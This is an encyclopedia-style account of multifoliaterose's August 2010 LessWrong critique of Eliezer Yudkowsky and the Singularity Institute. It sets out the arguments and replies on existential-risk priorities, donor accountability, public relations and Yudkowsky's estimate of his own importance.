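# Multifoliaterose's 2010 criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, and the replies

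## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the four posts of August 2010

In August 2010 a user of the discussion site LessWrong called multifoliaterose published four posts criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, and the charity he had co-founded, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both sides wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, but they disagreed over whether the institute was helping. Multifoliaterose argued that Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance and the institute's lack of openness damaged the cause. Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman and many other readers replied, and multifoliaterose later withdrew or narrowed part of his case.

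### The institute and its donors

The institute committed on its website to developing "friendly" AI, preventing harm from unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought about humanity's future. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Michael Vassar was the institute's president and Yudkowsky a research fellow. Yudkowsky described the division of labour that summer in a comment on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post by a user named XiXiDu. He wrote that Vassar was leading while he himself was working on a book. After the book, he planned to study mathematics for a year and then return to Friendly AI research. He led on questions such as the form of an AI's goal system, but not on whom to hire.

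The Singularity Institute was a small organisation funded by donations. A reader of *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), the first of Multifoliaterose's four posts, looked up the institute's 2008 tax filing and found $88,610 in pay for Yudkowsky, about $97,000 for two other employees combined, and about $200,000 in total staff costs. At that size, a single private donor could matter. One supporter who replied to XiXiDu had covered more than 3 percent of the institute's operating costs for the year on what the supporter called an upper-middle-class income. The same supporter thought the institute would very likely fail.

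Besides paying its staff, the institute ran a visiting fellows programme and a public conference, the Singularity Summit. A comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a later critique, mentions that the institute also spent money on AI research by Ben Goertzel and on flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows. According to another passage in that discussion, charities commonly take years to develop from a group of enthusiasts led by a board or one person into an organisation with professional staff, and the institute fit this pattern.

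LessWrong was the institute's main public venue, and the institute found both recruits and donors there. The institute hosted the site, which Yudkowsky had started as a place to discuss human rationality. His long series of essays, the "Sequences", was the site's core reading. Members voted posts and comments up or down, and the running total appeared as a score. Roko (2010), in *Aspergers Poll Results*, cited a traffic counter showing 3,000 visitors on one day in May, and another user put the daily figure at about 8,000.

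Donors to the Singularity Institute could not observe whether it had slightly lowered the chance of extinction, so they had to rely on the arguments and on trust in the people making them. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a mid-year post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky took the risks of AI seriously but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He added in late August that projects with some tangible short- or medium-term effect are more accountable, because events can show that their backers are wrong.

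### The critic and the occasion

Multifoliaterose, whom commenters called Jonah, described himself as a graduate student in pure mathematics, and he gave to charities that GiveWell recommended. He had raised his concerns about the institute in a LessWrong comment in July, before the series began. When the user Vladimir_Nesov suggested that he take them to the institute directly, he corresponded with Vassar.

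LessWrong users were already uneasy. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by Roko, who then left. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one user called the episode a public-relations disaster and said they had wondered whether to stay associated with LessWrong. Another said it had led him to lower his estimate of the institute's chances of success.

XiXiDu's post was the more direct prompt. He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but could not tell whether it had any foundation. He said that estimates were based on other estimates and that no third party had examined them, yet people were giving considerable sums. He called the structure a castle in the air. He also asked why people who knew the subject, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson, seemed much less alarmed. The post drew more than 500 comments. Some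 regulars found it poorly informed, while others had long wanted the institute to defend its more controversial claims in detail. Multifoliaterose sympathized somewhat with both groups.

Yudkowsky answered XiXiDu at length but in a hurry, because he was preparing for the Singularity Summit. He asked other users to find links to support his points. The summit also overlapped with the start of Multifoliaterose's series and kept institute staff from replying at first.

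The first post, on how Yudkowsky's claims affect listeners, appeared shortly before 17 August. *Other Existential Risks* followed on the 17th and scored 40 points. On 18 August, commenting on GiveWell's blog as "Jonah S.", Multifoliaterose wrote that explaining his position would take several more posts. *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, on Yudkowsky's estimate of his own importance, appeared on 19 August and scored 28 points. *Transparency and Accountability*, on the institute's openness to donors, followed on 21 August and scored 20. A retrospective, *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, appeared on 1 October and scored 50.

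### Was AI the right risk to work on?

In *Other Existential Risks*, Multifoliaterose tried to test the institute's case on its merits. He could find no detailed statement of that case, so he reconstructed it as two claims, drawing on the institute's website and Yudkowsky's essays, and invited the institute to confirm or correct them.

The first claim was that, at the margin, the best way for an organisation with SIAI's resources to prevent an existential catastrophe was to promote Friendly AI research, oppose unsafe AI and encourage rational thought. "At the margin" refers to the effect of the next unit of money or effort, so the claim could be true even if other risks deserved more attention in total. The second claim was that donating to SIAI was the most cost-effective way for a donor to reduce existential risk. He was less sure that the institute held this one. In September he added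 that some videos of Yudkowsky were evidence that it did, but that it was still unclear whether Yudkowsky spoke for the institute.

The post addressed the first claim, except for the part about rational thought. Multifoliaterose held that such a claim needs a quantitative comparison between what a given effort achieves against AI risk and what it achieves against nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. He knew of no such comparison from the institute.

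Yudkowsky had said in conversation that superintelligent AI would arrive in "one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". Multifoliaterose conceded that if this was right, the first claim was true, but he saw no reason to give it a high probability. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson challenged Yudkowsky on this in a recorded dialogue, Yudkowsky had offered only what Multifoliaterose called throwaway remarks. To his knowledge, nobody at the institute had published a detailed case for such a short timescale.

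Shulman gave the most substantial reply. He pointed out that the period from 2010 to 2100 was one and a half times as long as the history of AI to date. Progress in theory is hard to predict, but computing hardware had improved steadily. Cheap hardware helps because some methods work better with more of it, researchers can run more experiments, and a growing technology industry employs more researchers. Brain imaging was also likely to improve by orders of magnitude and reveal something about how intelligence works. Shulman concluded that a good share of the probability belonged in the next one to ten decades. Multifoliaterose thanked him for "finally" engaging with the question and promised to think about it.

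Shulman's conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's because it does not favour the early decades, and it is not enough by itself to trigger the critic's concession. With a moderate probability spread over a century, one still has to compare AI with the other risks. Another commenter thought the quantitative analysis impossible in principle, because anyone who knew exactly which obstacles remained would be most of the way to building the machine. Supporters therefore argued from the number of separate routes to AI, any one of which might succeed. That is a fair reason for not naming a year, but it does not justify omitting rough ranges, which would have been enough to begin the comparison.

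Two other arguments treated AI as a special case regardless of when it would arrive. The user timtyler wanted intelligent machines soon because they could help humanity out of its current vulnerable position. Multifoliaterose agreed that a Friendly AI would reduce every other risk, but answered that it might be so far off that people would have to survive those risks without it. Vladimir_Nesov reasoned that humanity must eventually get Friendly AI right or perish, so it might as well start working on it. Multifoliaterose respected this position but weighed it differently, because work on AI takes effort away from addressing nearer dangers.

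Some users also argued that advanced technologies were so neglected that the next dollar would do the most good there. The critic thought all existential risks were neglected, and suggested that a problem may attract little effort because people can do nothing about it. Shulman replied that it matters why each risk gets the attention it does. Governments fund work on engineered diseases because smaller outbreaks kill many people, and on nuclear weapons because of the expected casualties of an ordinary nuclear war, with protection against extinction as a by-product. In 2010, AI posed hardly any comparable smaller danger, although military drones were beginning to draw interest to "machine ethics".

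A further commenter listed the quantities that would settle the matter. Let *P* be the probability that a risk leads to existential disaster, *R* the money already going into reducing it, and *r* the proportion by which 1 percent more money would cut the risk. The reduction in probability per extra dollar is then

*P* × *r* / (0.01 × *R*).

A neglected risk has a small *R*, which raises the result, but an intractable one has a small *r*, which lowers it, and that was the critic's point about neglect. The closest the discussion came to real figures was on asteroids. Multifoliaterose had heard from a friend in applied physics that dealing with them might cost $100 million or less, perhaps as little as $10 million, and thought it might be worth doing. Shulman doubted that even this was cost-effective.

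Commenters also challenged the critic's definition of the rival risks. Some had objected that nuclear war or resource shortage would be very unlikely to kill everyone. He replied that any event which permanently kept humanity from a vastly better future counted as existential. A commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. By that estimate, if a disaster would set humanity back 10,000 years, lowering its probability by ten percentage points is worth only as much as lowering existential risk by 0.0001 of a percentage point. The critic said he was concerned with permanent setbacks, so the dispute turned to whether a collapse could be permanent. The user JoshuaZ feared that it could, since civilisation had already used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach.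 Shulman thought, without much confidence, that civilisation would probably recover, because survivors could turn to biomass and hydropower. Another user, ewbrownv, observed that no society with even colonial-era technology had ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level. These replies weaken the case for resource shortage as a rival to AI, but they don't address engineered pandemics.

Another critic, the user rwallace, regarded work on Friendly AI as harmful. He argued that humanity's position was unstable and that anything that slowed technological progress gave some other disaster more time to strike.

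### Intelligence as a credential

Part of *Other Existential Risks* discussed Yudkowsky's reply to XiXiDu. Yudkowsky had told XiXiDu to read the essays on quantum mechanics and then talk to his clever friends, who he said would turn out to be nowhere near LessWrong's standards of rationality. Multifoliaterose took this to mean that people should believe the institute because its members were very intelligent. As a counterexample, he cited Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his research institute in 1970 and founded a group devoted to human survival. Former colleagues remembered Grothendieck as politically naive and ineffective. Multifoliaterose added that if brilliance was the reason to believe someone, other people worried about the human future were far more brilliant than Yudkowsky.

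Several readers thought that Multifoliaterose had misread Yudkowsky's remark. The user jimmy pointed out that Yudkowsky had appealed to rationality, the ability to weigh evidence well, which a brilliant man with foolish politics can lack. Paul Crowley added that XiXiDu had invited such an answer by asking who believed the institute's claims instead of addressing the object-level arguments about AI itself. Both points are sound, but Multifoliaterose reasonably asked jimmy how closely skill in judging interpretations of quantum mechanics goes with skill in judging existential risks. Jimmy agreed that Yudkowsky had appealed to authority, and maintained only that it was a more relevant kind.

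Multifoliaterose wrote that the institute could credibly make the first claim, but not with confidence. He favoured gathering more information about all existential risks before choosing one, and acknowledged that he might be totally wrong.

### The claim about donations

He never gave the second claim the same treatment. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* he postponed the rest of his evaluation to explain why self-doubt matters and give the institute's staff a chance to respond, and the series ended before he returned to it. Readers had already begun to examine the claim. One user, ata, thought that the institute should publish a plain case for donating, and another pointed to a page that seemed to do so. A third, utilitymonster, found that on this page the institute described a problem and said it was working on the problem, but gave no reason to think it did so better than anyone else.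 Wei Dai noted that donors could also give to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or the Lifeboat Foundation.

Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead gave the second claim its closest examination that month, in an exchange on GiveWell's blog. They focused on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky suspected that the institute's case was a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for giving money that relies on an enormous payoff whose probability nobody can estimate. Beckstead compared the case to voting. A vote in an American swing state has perhaps one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet few people call voting irrational for that reason. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive. One chance in 10 million of achieving that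 would still save seven expected lives, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do as much.

Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities in themselves, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. Beckstead answered that a donor needs only a lower bound, and can be confident that a probability exceeds one in a million without knowing what it is. Karnofsky could not supply even a lower bound for the institute's chances of success. He granted that someone who felt sure they exceeded 0.01 percent would reach a different conclusion about donating.

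## Testimony about listeners: did Yudkowsky's claims put people off existential risk?

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could quantify the good the institute might do. Multifoliaterose went further, arguing in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, the first post in his series, that a donation to the institute probably did harm because of the way Yudkowsky talked about himself.

### The argument

Multifoliaterose started from a view most LessWrong readers accepted, that governments and universities neglect existential risk and that more people should think about it. He argued that talking about the subject helps only if the audience believes the speaker. A listener who hears an incredible claim becomes more skeptical of the speaker's other claims, and then thinks less of the cause the speaker represents. He took this mechanism from the LessWrong essayist Yvain, who had compared the mind to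 the site's voting system: an attack by one Palestinian takes a few points from "Palestinians", and a witty remark by Richard Dawkins adds some to "atheism". Multifoliaterose concluded that a speaker whom enough of the audience disbelieves makes people less willing to think about extinction, and so raises the risk of it, even if everything the speaker says is true.

Multifoliaterose thought listeners react most strongly when they suspect the speaker of seeking status. He again drew on Yvain, who had suggested that conspiracy theories appeal to people because they feel important when they know a secret the rest of the world is too complacent to see. Multifoliaterose said his acquaintances put some of Yudkowsky's claims in the same category.

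His example came from a video in which Yudkowsky described what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up to carry on the work. For the moment, Yudkowsky said, "I don't know of any other person who could do that".

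Multifoliaterose wrote that listeners could easily construe Yudkowsky's remark as a claim that his work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, and that they could not check such a claim. He did not write that Yudkowsky had called himself the most valuable person alive, but some readers did not make this distinction. The user JRMayne took Yudkowsky to be saying that he was the most important person in human history, and Yudkowsky complained that people were confusing what he had said with what someone could make of it. JRMayne answered that his reading came from Yudkowsky's own statements, not the post. Multifoliaterose then invited Yudkowsky to disown the claim publicly. The exchange is modest evidence for the post, because JRMayne took existential risk seriously, had interpreted the remarks this way, and thought much less of the institute's prospects as a result.

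Multifoliaterose concluded that donating to the institute would, in expectation, set back efforts to reduce existential risk, though he allowed that reasonable people could disagree. He argued that donors should withhold their money and tell the institute they would give it if and only if staff took great care to avoid claims that people find incredible. He attributed the problem to Yudkowsky's social naivety and did not accuse him of bad faith.

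Even if Yudkowsky's remarks put people off existential risk, a donation to the Singularity Institute would do net harm only if it led to more such remarks, or spread them to more people, and the damage exceeded any good the money did through research and conferences. The post estimates neither the damage nor the good. Yudkowsky could also have kept making such remarks on a smaller budget.

### What listeners reported

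The evidence that Yudkowsky's claims put people off existential risk was testimony. Multifoliaterose said he had met many clever people in graduate school who he wished would take existential risk more seriously, and that most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. In the comments, he added that he had seen at once that some of Yudkowsky's writing was important, but that the claims he found outlandish had delayed his own serious thinking about the subject.

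A newcomer to LessWrong called the post's main point an understatement. This commenter claimed to be someone the community should win over easily, with the right intellectual background, a taste for contrarian views and little deference to academic respectability. But things on the site kept raising "red flags", the worst being the abuse that, in the newcomer's view, had driven Roko away. Still, the newcomer did not fully endorse any of Multifoliaterose's specific complaints, and reported finding the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson persuasive about the risks of technology. The comment therefore supports the general worry about the community's image more than the argument about self-importance, and it counts against the post on whether Yudkowsky had made this reader care less about existential risk.

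Another commenter had come to the subject entirely through Yudkowsky. They had noticed the institute's name in late 2006 or early 2007 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky was then writing. He explained reasoning so clearly that they became willing to hear him out on anything, however strange it sounded. They asked why other clever people couldn't read the essays and see the same thing. Multifoliaterose replied that he knew people with similar histories, but that his claim was about the average listener. He guessed that this commenter, like himself, was unusually open to odd ideas. He said mathematics students could tell Yudkowsky from a UFO enthusiast but dismissed him anyway, mostly out of conformity. He suggested, without vouching for the figures, that perhaps only the least conformist 1 percent of people would take an interest at present, and that better public relations could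 raise that to 5 percent.

A third reader, who had rarely seen a negative reaction to Yudkowsky and never in person, wanted more evidence. The meteorite video had only about 500 views on YouTube, presumably mostly from sympathisers. Multifoliaterose conceded that he had chosen it as a vivid example, but said milder remarks of the same kind had reached more people. He had regularly encountered ridicule of Yudkowsky, though not hatred, and interpreted it as a way of lowering the status of someone who claims too much of it.

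The reader who had asked offered a different explanation for the ridicule. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, sounds absurd to most people, as does human-level AI, and Yudkowsky had no doctorate. If people were laughing at these things, a more modest tone would change little. One commenter admired Yudkowsky's writing but felt an urge to keep a distance from him when talking to people they respected. This commenter thought Yudkowsky would attract nearly as much scorn if he were always dignified and measured, and that only avoiding certain topics altogether would have made a significant difference. This is a serious difficulty for Multifoliaterose's remedy, because the institute could hardly avoid the topic of AI. It doesn't contradict his observation that people were put off, and the commenter's embarrassment is an example of a social effect the post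 had described, in which people avoid a subject so as not to be associated with its advocates.

XiXiDu added a batch of hostile remarks about Yudkowsky, collected over a few weeks from people who, he said, worked directly on reducing existential risk. He later acknowledged that some of the remarks relied on false information about Yudkowsky's background. One commenter argued that anything popular enough attracts some negative reactions, so the useful figure would be the share of a given group who react badly, and for what reason. Quotations selected in an unknown way cannot provide that. Another commenter replied that the objection fails if the people quoted are representative, which is true, but nobody had shown that they were.

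The same problem affects the testimony on both sides. People who comment on LessWrong have mostly stayed, so the thread under-represents people who dismissed Yudkowsky after one video and left, as well as people who had no reaction. Multifoliaterose's acquaintances were largely graduate students in one subject, and he heard from those who had an opinion to share. The argument also requires evidence that people's interest in existential risk changed, and reports of a low opinion of Yudkowsky don't provide it, because someone who thinks he is a crank might never have become interested in the subject anyway.

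Even a good survey of opinions would not show how large the effects were. Suppose that for every 100 people who hear Yudkowsky, one takes up the problem as a career and 50 become slightly more dismissive. Whether the cause has gained depends on how much that one person achieves and on who the 50 are. One commenter argued that a person who thinks you are nuts donates no less than a person who has never heard of you, so an organisation may do well at fundraising by dividing opinion. That argument works for small donors, but not when the offended listener would otherwise have helped or has influence over others. Multifoliaterose was concerned about these listeners.

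### Did the institute do more good than harm?

Shulman accepted that the institute had somewhat damaged the cause's reputation but thought its net effect was positive. One commenter, arguing for a similar view, said that Yudkowsky had attracted remarkable support for beliefs that sound insane on the surface. His backers included the technology billionaire Peter Thiel, who the commenter thought might have stayed away if Yudkowsky had put less effort into rational argument.

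Multifoliaterose replied in the post itself. If Shulman was right, he wrote, then a donation did help, but withholding it until the institute met the stated condition would help more. Such an offer works only if the institute expects to get the money once it complies. JRMayne said he would not give even if Yudkowsky stopped making such statements, because Yudkowsky would presumably still believe them. When a reader asked Multifoliaterose about his own intentions, he said that more careful talk would not be enough for him either, and that the institute would also have to become far more open. So the two potential donors most sympathetic to the post were not offering the bargain it proposed.

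Multifoliaterose's argument could also be applied to his own post. A reader noticed that it was the eighth Google result for "existential risk", and it soon rose to seventh, so someone looking up the subject for the first time would find an attack on one of the few organisations working on it. Multifoliaterose agreed that the post should not be among the first things people found, but thought the benefits of raising the issue outweighed the harm. He argued that survival depended much more on people's willingness to think about the risks than on the institute's reputation. This is a fair defence, but it assumes that readers can separate the cause from its advocates, which he had argued they often fail to do.

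### Which listeners mattered?

According to Multifoliaterose, Vassar replied in their correspondence that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational for their thinking about existential risk to be worthwhile. Multifoliaterose said he might have misunderstood and asked Vassar to state his position publicly, but he did not find the position credible as he understood it. He argued in the comments that people who dismiss Yudkowsky too quickly are making a mistake but may still reason very well about other things.

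One reader defended Vassar's reported position by arguing that the people who most need to understand the danger are those likely to build or fund AI. Another pointed out that funders are not always careful reasoners, and argued that an extra $100 million for existential risk would help even if much of it went to the less likely risks. Others named officials, legislators, investors and young people choosing careers as audiences that also mattered. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky's writing on cryonics might bring him highly rational colleagues, but expected it to make him less effective at warning other AI projects, which the commenter considered the better way to reduce the risk. On that view, his manner was putting off the people Vassar's defender most wanted to reach.

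Yudkowsky put his own preference more mildly, saying he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who think the idea is "cool" and do nothing. (Copies of the thread omit his name, but the replies address the writer as the man whose strange statements are under discussion.) He asked readers to take him as aiming at the top 5 percent, but added that he still cared how fast ideas spread, because that determines how many people the 5 percent is drawn from.

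This concession brings Yudkowsky close to his critic's position. Off-putting remarks harm his strategy if they drive away either the best listeners or the people who would have told those listeners about him. Multifoliaterose told him that he alienated even very good rationalists more often than he needed to. Multifoliaterose also objected that politicians matter and that few members of Congress would pass Yudkowsky's test. One commenter expected nothing useful from Congress anyway, recalling that its members had denounced prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as "terror markets". Another thought no one in a democracy could safely ignore the other 95 percent, since they choose the people who control nuclear weapons.

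### Candour and confidence

Several readers objected on principle. One accused the post of advocating public hypocrisy. This commenter used to wait nervously for Yudkowsky to backpedal when an interviewer asked him something awkward, but had come to admire him for answering directly. The commenter argued that people see through speakers who hide their beliefs. In this commenter's view, the public tolerates such behavior from politicians as a necessary evil, but does not yet see anyone working on existential risk as necessary. Someone replied that voters say they hate politicians but elect them anyway.

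Multifoliaterose denied that he wanted staff to say things they did not believe. He thought the right balance between frankness and public relations varied from case to case, and that staff should not express controversial views without substantial evidence. He noted that organisations routinely reveal some things only when asked. A commenter wanted to know what Yudkowsky should say when a potential donor asks him outright whether the institute's work is worth more than everyone else's. Staying silent until asked does not help with that question, which a charity seeking donations will often get.

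The user Jordan wished the institute would tone down its claims, but also saw a practical danger that anyone who read the new, tamer statements and then found the old ones might conclude that a cult was polishing its image. Multifoliaterose suggested keeping the claims but acknowledging that they sound "out there" and that the speaker has thought hard about them. Jordan found such phrases unconvincing and preferred that the speaker visibly struggle with a conclusion and accept it because of the evidence. Multifoliaterose liked that better than his own version. By then both men were discussing how Yudkowsky should present his claims rather than what he should claim, and the charge of hypocrisy is much weaker against a change in presentation.

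Vladimir_Nesov objected that people can't choose how confident they are, only how confident they appear, and that "changing the apparent level of confidence is equivalent to lying". A programmer in the thread doubted that listeners hear confidence as a probability. The programmer's colleagues complained about hearing "maybe" and "probably" too often, even though, by the programmer's account, those words accurately described how often the code worked.

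Multifoliaterose gave his considered answer that October in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He argued that a speaker who gives the reasons before the conclusion sounds less certain, at least at first, without misstating anything. He thought this order also made for better discussion, and admitted that he should have used it himself before announcing how little chance he gave Yudkowsky's project. Nesov's objection holds against a speaker who believes something at 90 percent and reports 60, but not against one who only changes the order of presentation, so the critic's answer succeeds on that point. Reordering would have done little for the meteorite remark, though, because its content was troubling and listeners would still have had no way to check it.

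### Yudkowsky's later audience

Yudkowsky's audience has since grown far beyond a video with 500 views. *Time* magazine published his call to shut down advanced AI development in 2023, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. His early remarks did not keep him or the subject from a mass readership, whatever damage they did. But a more modest advocate might have reached more people, or reached them sooner, and by 2025 chatbots had given the public other reasons to think about AI. The book's reception is also a poor test of what Multifoliaterose predicted, because the book argues that AI is dangerous, not that Yudkowsky and Soares are important. LessWrong readers still disagree about Yudkowsky's average effect. Some believe that far fewer people would have taken the danger seriously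 without him, while at least one began to worry about his public statements when the *Time* article appeared.

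## Reference classes and probability estimates: was Yudkowsky's view of his own importance justified?

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, Multifoliaterose turned from how Yudkowsky sounded to whether anyone in his position could have good grounds for thinking himself so important.

### Pride in self-doubt

In the post, Multifoliaterose disagreed with Yudkowsky's essay "Tsuyoku Naritai!" (Japanese for "I want to become stronger"). Yudkowsky had urged readers not to take pride in confessing their biases, because people who are proud of a flaw may be reluctant to give it up. He wanted them to say what they planned to do about those biases. Multifoliaterose agreed in part. He accepted that people who dwell on human fallibility can stop trying to improve, and said he had spent years giving too much weight to confident people who had thought less carefully than he had.

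He still thought the advice was wrong. He argued that people do what makes them feel good, and evolution has made high status feel good, so they fit new facts into whatever story flatters them most. A fact that lowers your opinion of yourself hurts, and you will tend to explain it away unless something offsets the pain. Pride in being someone who doubts himself can offset it, and he called this pride the only potential immunization against self-serving stories. Part of his evidence was that in high school he had believed God had planned for him to save the human race.

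The two men disagree less than the post suggests. Yudkowsky objected to people confessing a bias and then doing nothing more about it, while Multifoliaterose wanted people to be able to notice the bias in the first place. Multifoliaterose's remedy also has a weakness he didn't discuss, which is that people can flatter themselves by thinking of themselves as self-doubting.

Multifoliaterose then applied the idea to Yudkowsky, arguing that the modern world is so complicated that nobody, however talented, can have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before doing something that "very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". Multifoliaterose wrote that anyone who currently believed this about himself was suffering from extreme delusions of grandeur.

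### Did Yudkowsky believe it?

Nobody had quoted Yudkowsky saying that he was the most important person in history. The phrase was JRMayne's, but Yudkowsky had not disputed it, or disowned it when invited to. The post treated his silence as further confirmation, but it is weak evidence, especially since he was busy with a conference.

Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow, then pointed to "The Level Above Mine", an essay in which Yudkowsky had acknowledged people of equal or greater ability. Multifoliaterose, who had not seen the essay, edited his post to say that it was reassuring and made him significantly less confident that Yudkowsky held the belief, though he still wanted an explicit denial. Airedale also read the meteorite remark differently, taking it to mean that replacing Yudkowsky would require both rare ability and a rare desire to spend one's life on Friendly AI. This would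 explain why Yudkowsky had named Vassar, who had the commitment but whose expertise was in other areas.

As evidence, Yudkowsky recounted asking Marcello Herreshoff whether he had met anyone with more "raw intellectual horsepower" than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff had named the mathematician John Conway, and Yudkowsky accepted that Conway was smarter. But he thought it might take more than a few dozen clever recruits to produce someone who was more brilliant, had a better early mathematical education and would make him obsolete. He also wrote that success was not assured, and he tried to deny being the protagonist because "the world is not a story, and does not have a ...". He put a double negative in that sentence, and readers argued over whether he had denied the charge or admitted it.

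The user Unknowns made the disputed belief more precise by splitting it into three statements:

1. I am critical to a Friendly AI project that has a significant chance of success.
2. Without this project there is no significant chance of Friendly AI.
3. Without Friendly AI, the world is doomed.

Unknowns thought that nobody could reasonably be very confident of all three at once. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 73 percent. Unknowns gave the first and third no more than 20 percent each and the second about 90 percent, which makes at most about 4 percent for all three. Yudkowsky replied that he certainly did not put the combination as high as 70 percent. This is the nearest he came to giving a figure, and it means he was not confidently claiming to be humanity's saviour.

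### Yudkowsky's reductio

Yudkowsky objected to the principle itself. He asked whether it meant that nobody is ever allowed to believe they are saving the world. Unknowns allowed exceptions, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, but not for someone relying on a long chain of intuitive reasoning decades before anything happened.

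Yudkowsky answered with a reductio ad absurdum, arguing that the principle leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose that reflective decision theory, which would describe how an agent should reason about modifying itself, is critical to Friendly AI and that almost nobody is working on it. Then anyone who knows this and is working on it has good reason to think their work enormously important. Under the principle, nobody can have good reason to think so, which means nobody can know the theory to be critical. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to reach this conclusion about AI from premises about psychology alone, so he rejected the principle. He wrote that the only way to learn whether the theory matters is to think about Friendly AI. His own policy was to do that and not to worry about how important it made him. If the situation looked ridiculous, he argued, people should blame the world for neglecting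 the problem.

Multifoliaterose unfairly called this reply distortionary. His post had said that no human could have good reason for the belief, and Yudkowsky responded to that claim as written. But the argument does have a gap, because reflective decision theory could be critical and neglected without making Yudkowsky the most important person in history. He would also have to be capable of solving the problem, and everyone else would have to be unlikely to solve it in time. Someone can accept the principle and agree that the theory is critical, yet deny either condition.

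One commenter denied that Yudkowsky was irreplaceable, using an argument credited to Shulman. If humanity needs to solve these problems, other people will probably take them up as they become urgent, even people who have never heard of Yudkowsky. If he died in a car accident, the world would lose his head start but would probably still find the solution. How much that head start matters depends on how long the theory takes to develop and how early the danger becomes obvious. It would matter most if the theory took decades and the warning came late.

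### khafra's reference class

The user khafra proposed a weaker version of the principle. It would place Yudkowsky in a reference class, a group of similar cases whose track record helps to judge a new one, rather than forbid the belief. The class was people who think they are among the most important in the world but have not already visibly changed it. Khafra argued that belonging to this class made it much less likely that Yudkowsky was that important. It was an open question whether the evidence about AI risk, and about how few people were working on it, could outweigh this. Multifoliaterose said this weaker version was what he had meant.

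Some invented numbers show how such a class works. Suppose that ten of the seven billion people alive in 2010 will turn out to be that important, that one of the ten believes it in advance, and that one in 100,000 of everyone else believes it of themselves. There are then about 70,000 mistaken believers for each correct one, so the belief is almost always wrong. Holding it still raises a person's chance of being that important from one in 700 million to about one in 70,000. Strictly, then, khafra's likelihood ratio favors the claim rather than counting against it, and the claim is improbable because such people are so rare.

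The calculation also shows how Yudkowsky could belong to a different reference class. If AI threatens everyone and only a few dozen people are working on the problem, he should be compared with those few dozen, and the odds for any one of them are far better than one in 70,000. Whether AI does threaten everyone is an object-level question, as Yudkowsky said. But he went too far in saying that arguments like his critic's can't possibly yield information about the real world. A donor who can't assess the technical case has to judge the person making it, and it helps to know how often similar people have been wrong.

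Commenters still disagreed about which reference class to use. One summed up the institute's pitch as that of a doomsday sect: doom is coming soon, give us your money, and you will live forever. Someone replied that religions threaten unbelievers in particular, whereas people who ignore AI risk would benefit just as much if someone else averted it. Another commenter thought that arguing from a general class while ignoring known details filtered the evidence. One detail in Yudkowsky's favor was that Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute the critics respected, had invited him to write two chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks.

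Another commenter, who didn't want to diagnose anyone, worried about insularity rather than self-confidence. An organisation of idealists who had talked themselves into something false might look a lot like the Singularity Institute, and the commenter asked how an outsider could tell the difference. The commenter suggested testing the ideas on sceptics and publishing them with a reputable press. This is more useful than demanding self-doubt, because an outsider can check whether it has been done.

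### Claims about the world and claims about the person

The most careful defence of Yudkowsky came from a commenter who was working on Friendly AI too and admitted to an interest in the answer. The commenter complained that the post lumped separate questions together, and set out nine claims about a person X:

1. The world is in danger, and saving it would be far more important than most things people can do.
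2. It is possible to create Friendly AI.
3. Friendly AI, if possible, would help to save the world.
4. X's work helps to develop Friendly AI, if it is possible.
5. X's work helps to save the world.
6. Most people's work does not.
7. What X does is more important than what most other people do.
8. X believes claim 7.
9. X has delusions of grandeur.

Someone who heard claim 8 about a stranger would normally suspect claim 9. But if claim 7 is true, X is simply right. Claims 2, 3 and 4 imply claim 5, and claims 1, 5 and 6 then imply claim 7. Among these premises, only claim 4 is about X in particular. The commenter reasoned that if X is overconfident, the error must be in claim 4, and that even a small contribution to Friendly AI would be enough for claim 7. The commenter did think that Yudkowsky overrated his technical contribution, but not as much as the post suggested.

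Multifoliaterose agreed with almost all of this. He wrote that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99 percent of the population, and perhaps more. He denied only that Yudkowsky could credibly believe he was the person with the highest expected value who had ever lived. This is a large concession, but it still allows for some 700,000 people at or above Yudkowsky's level. JRMayne also saw that the list defended a milder belief than the one in dispute, and proposed adding to it that X thinks his activity is more important than everyone else's and that nobody else can do it.

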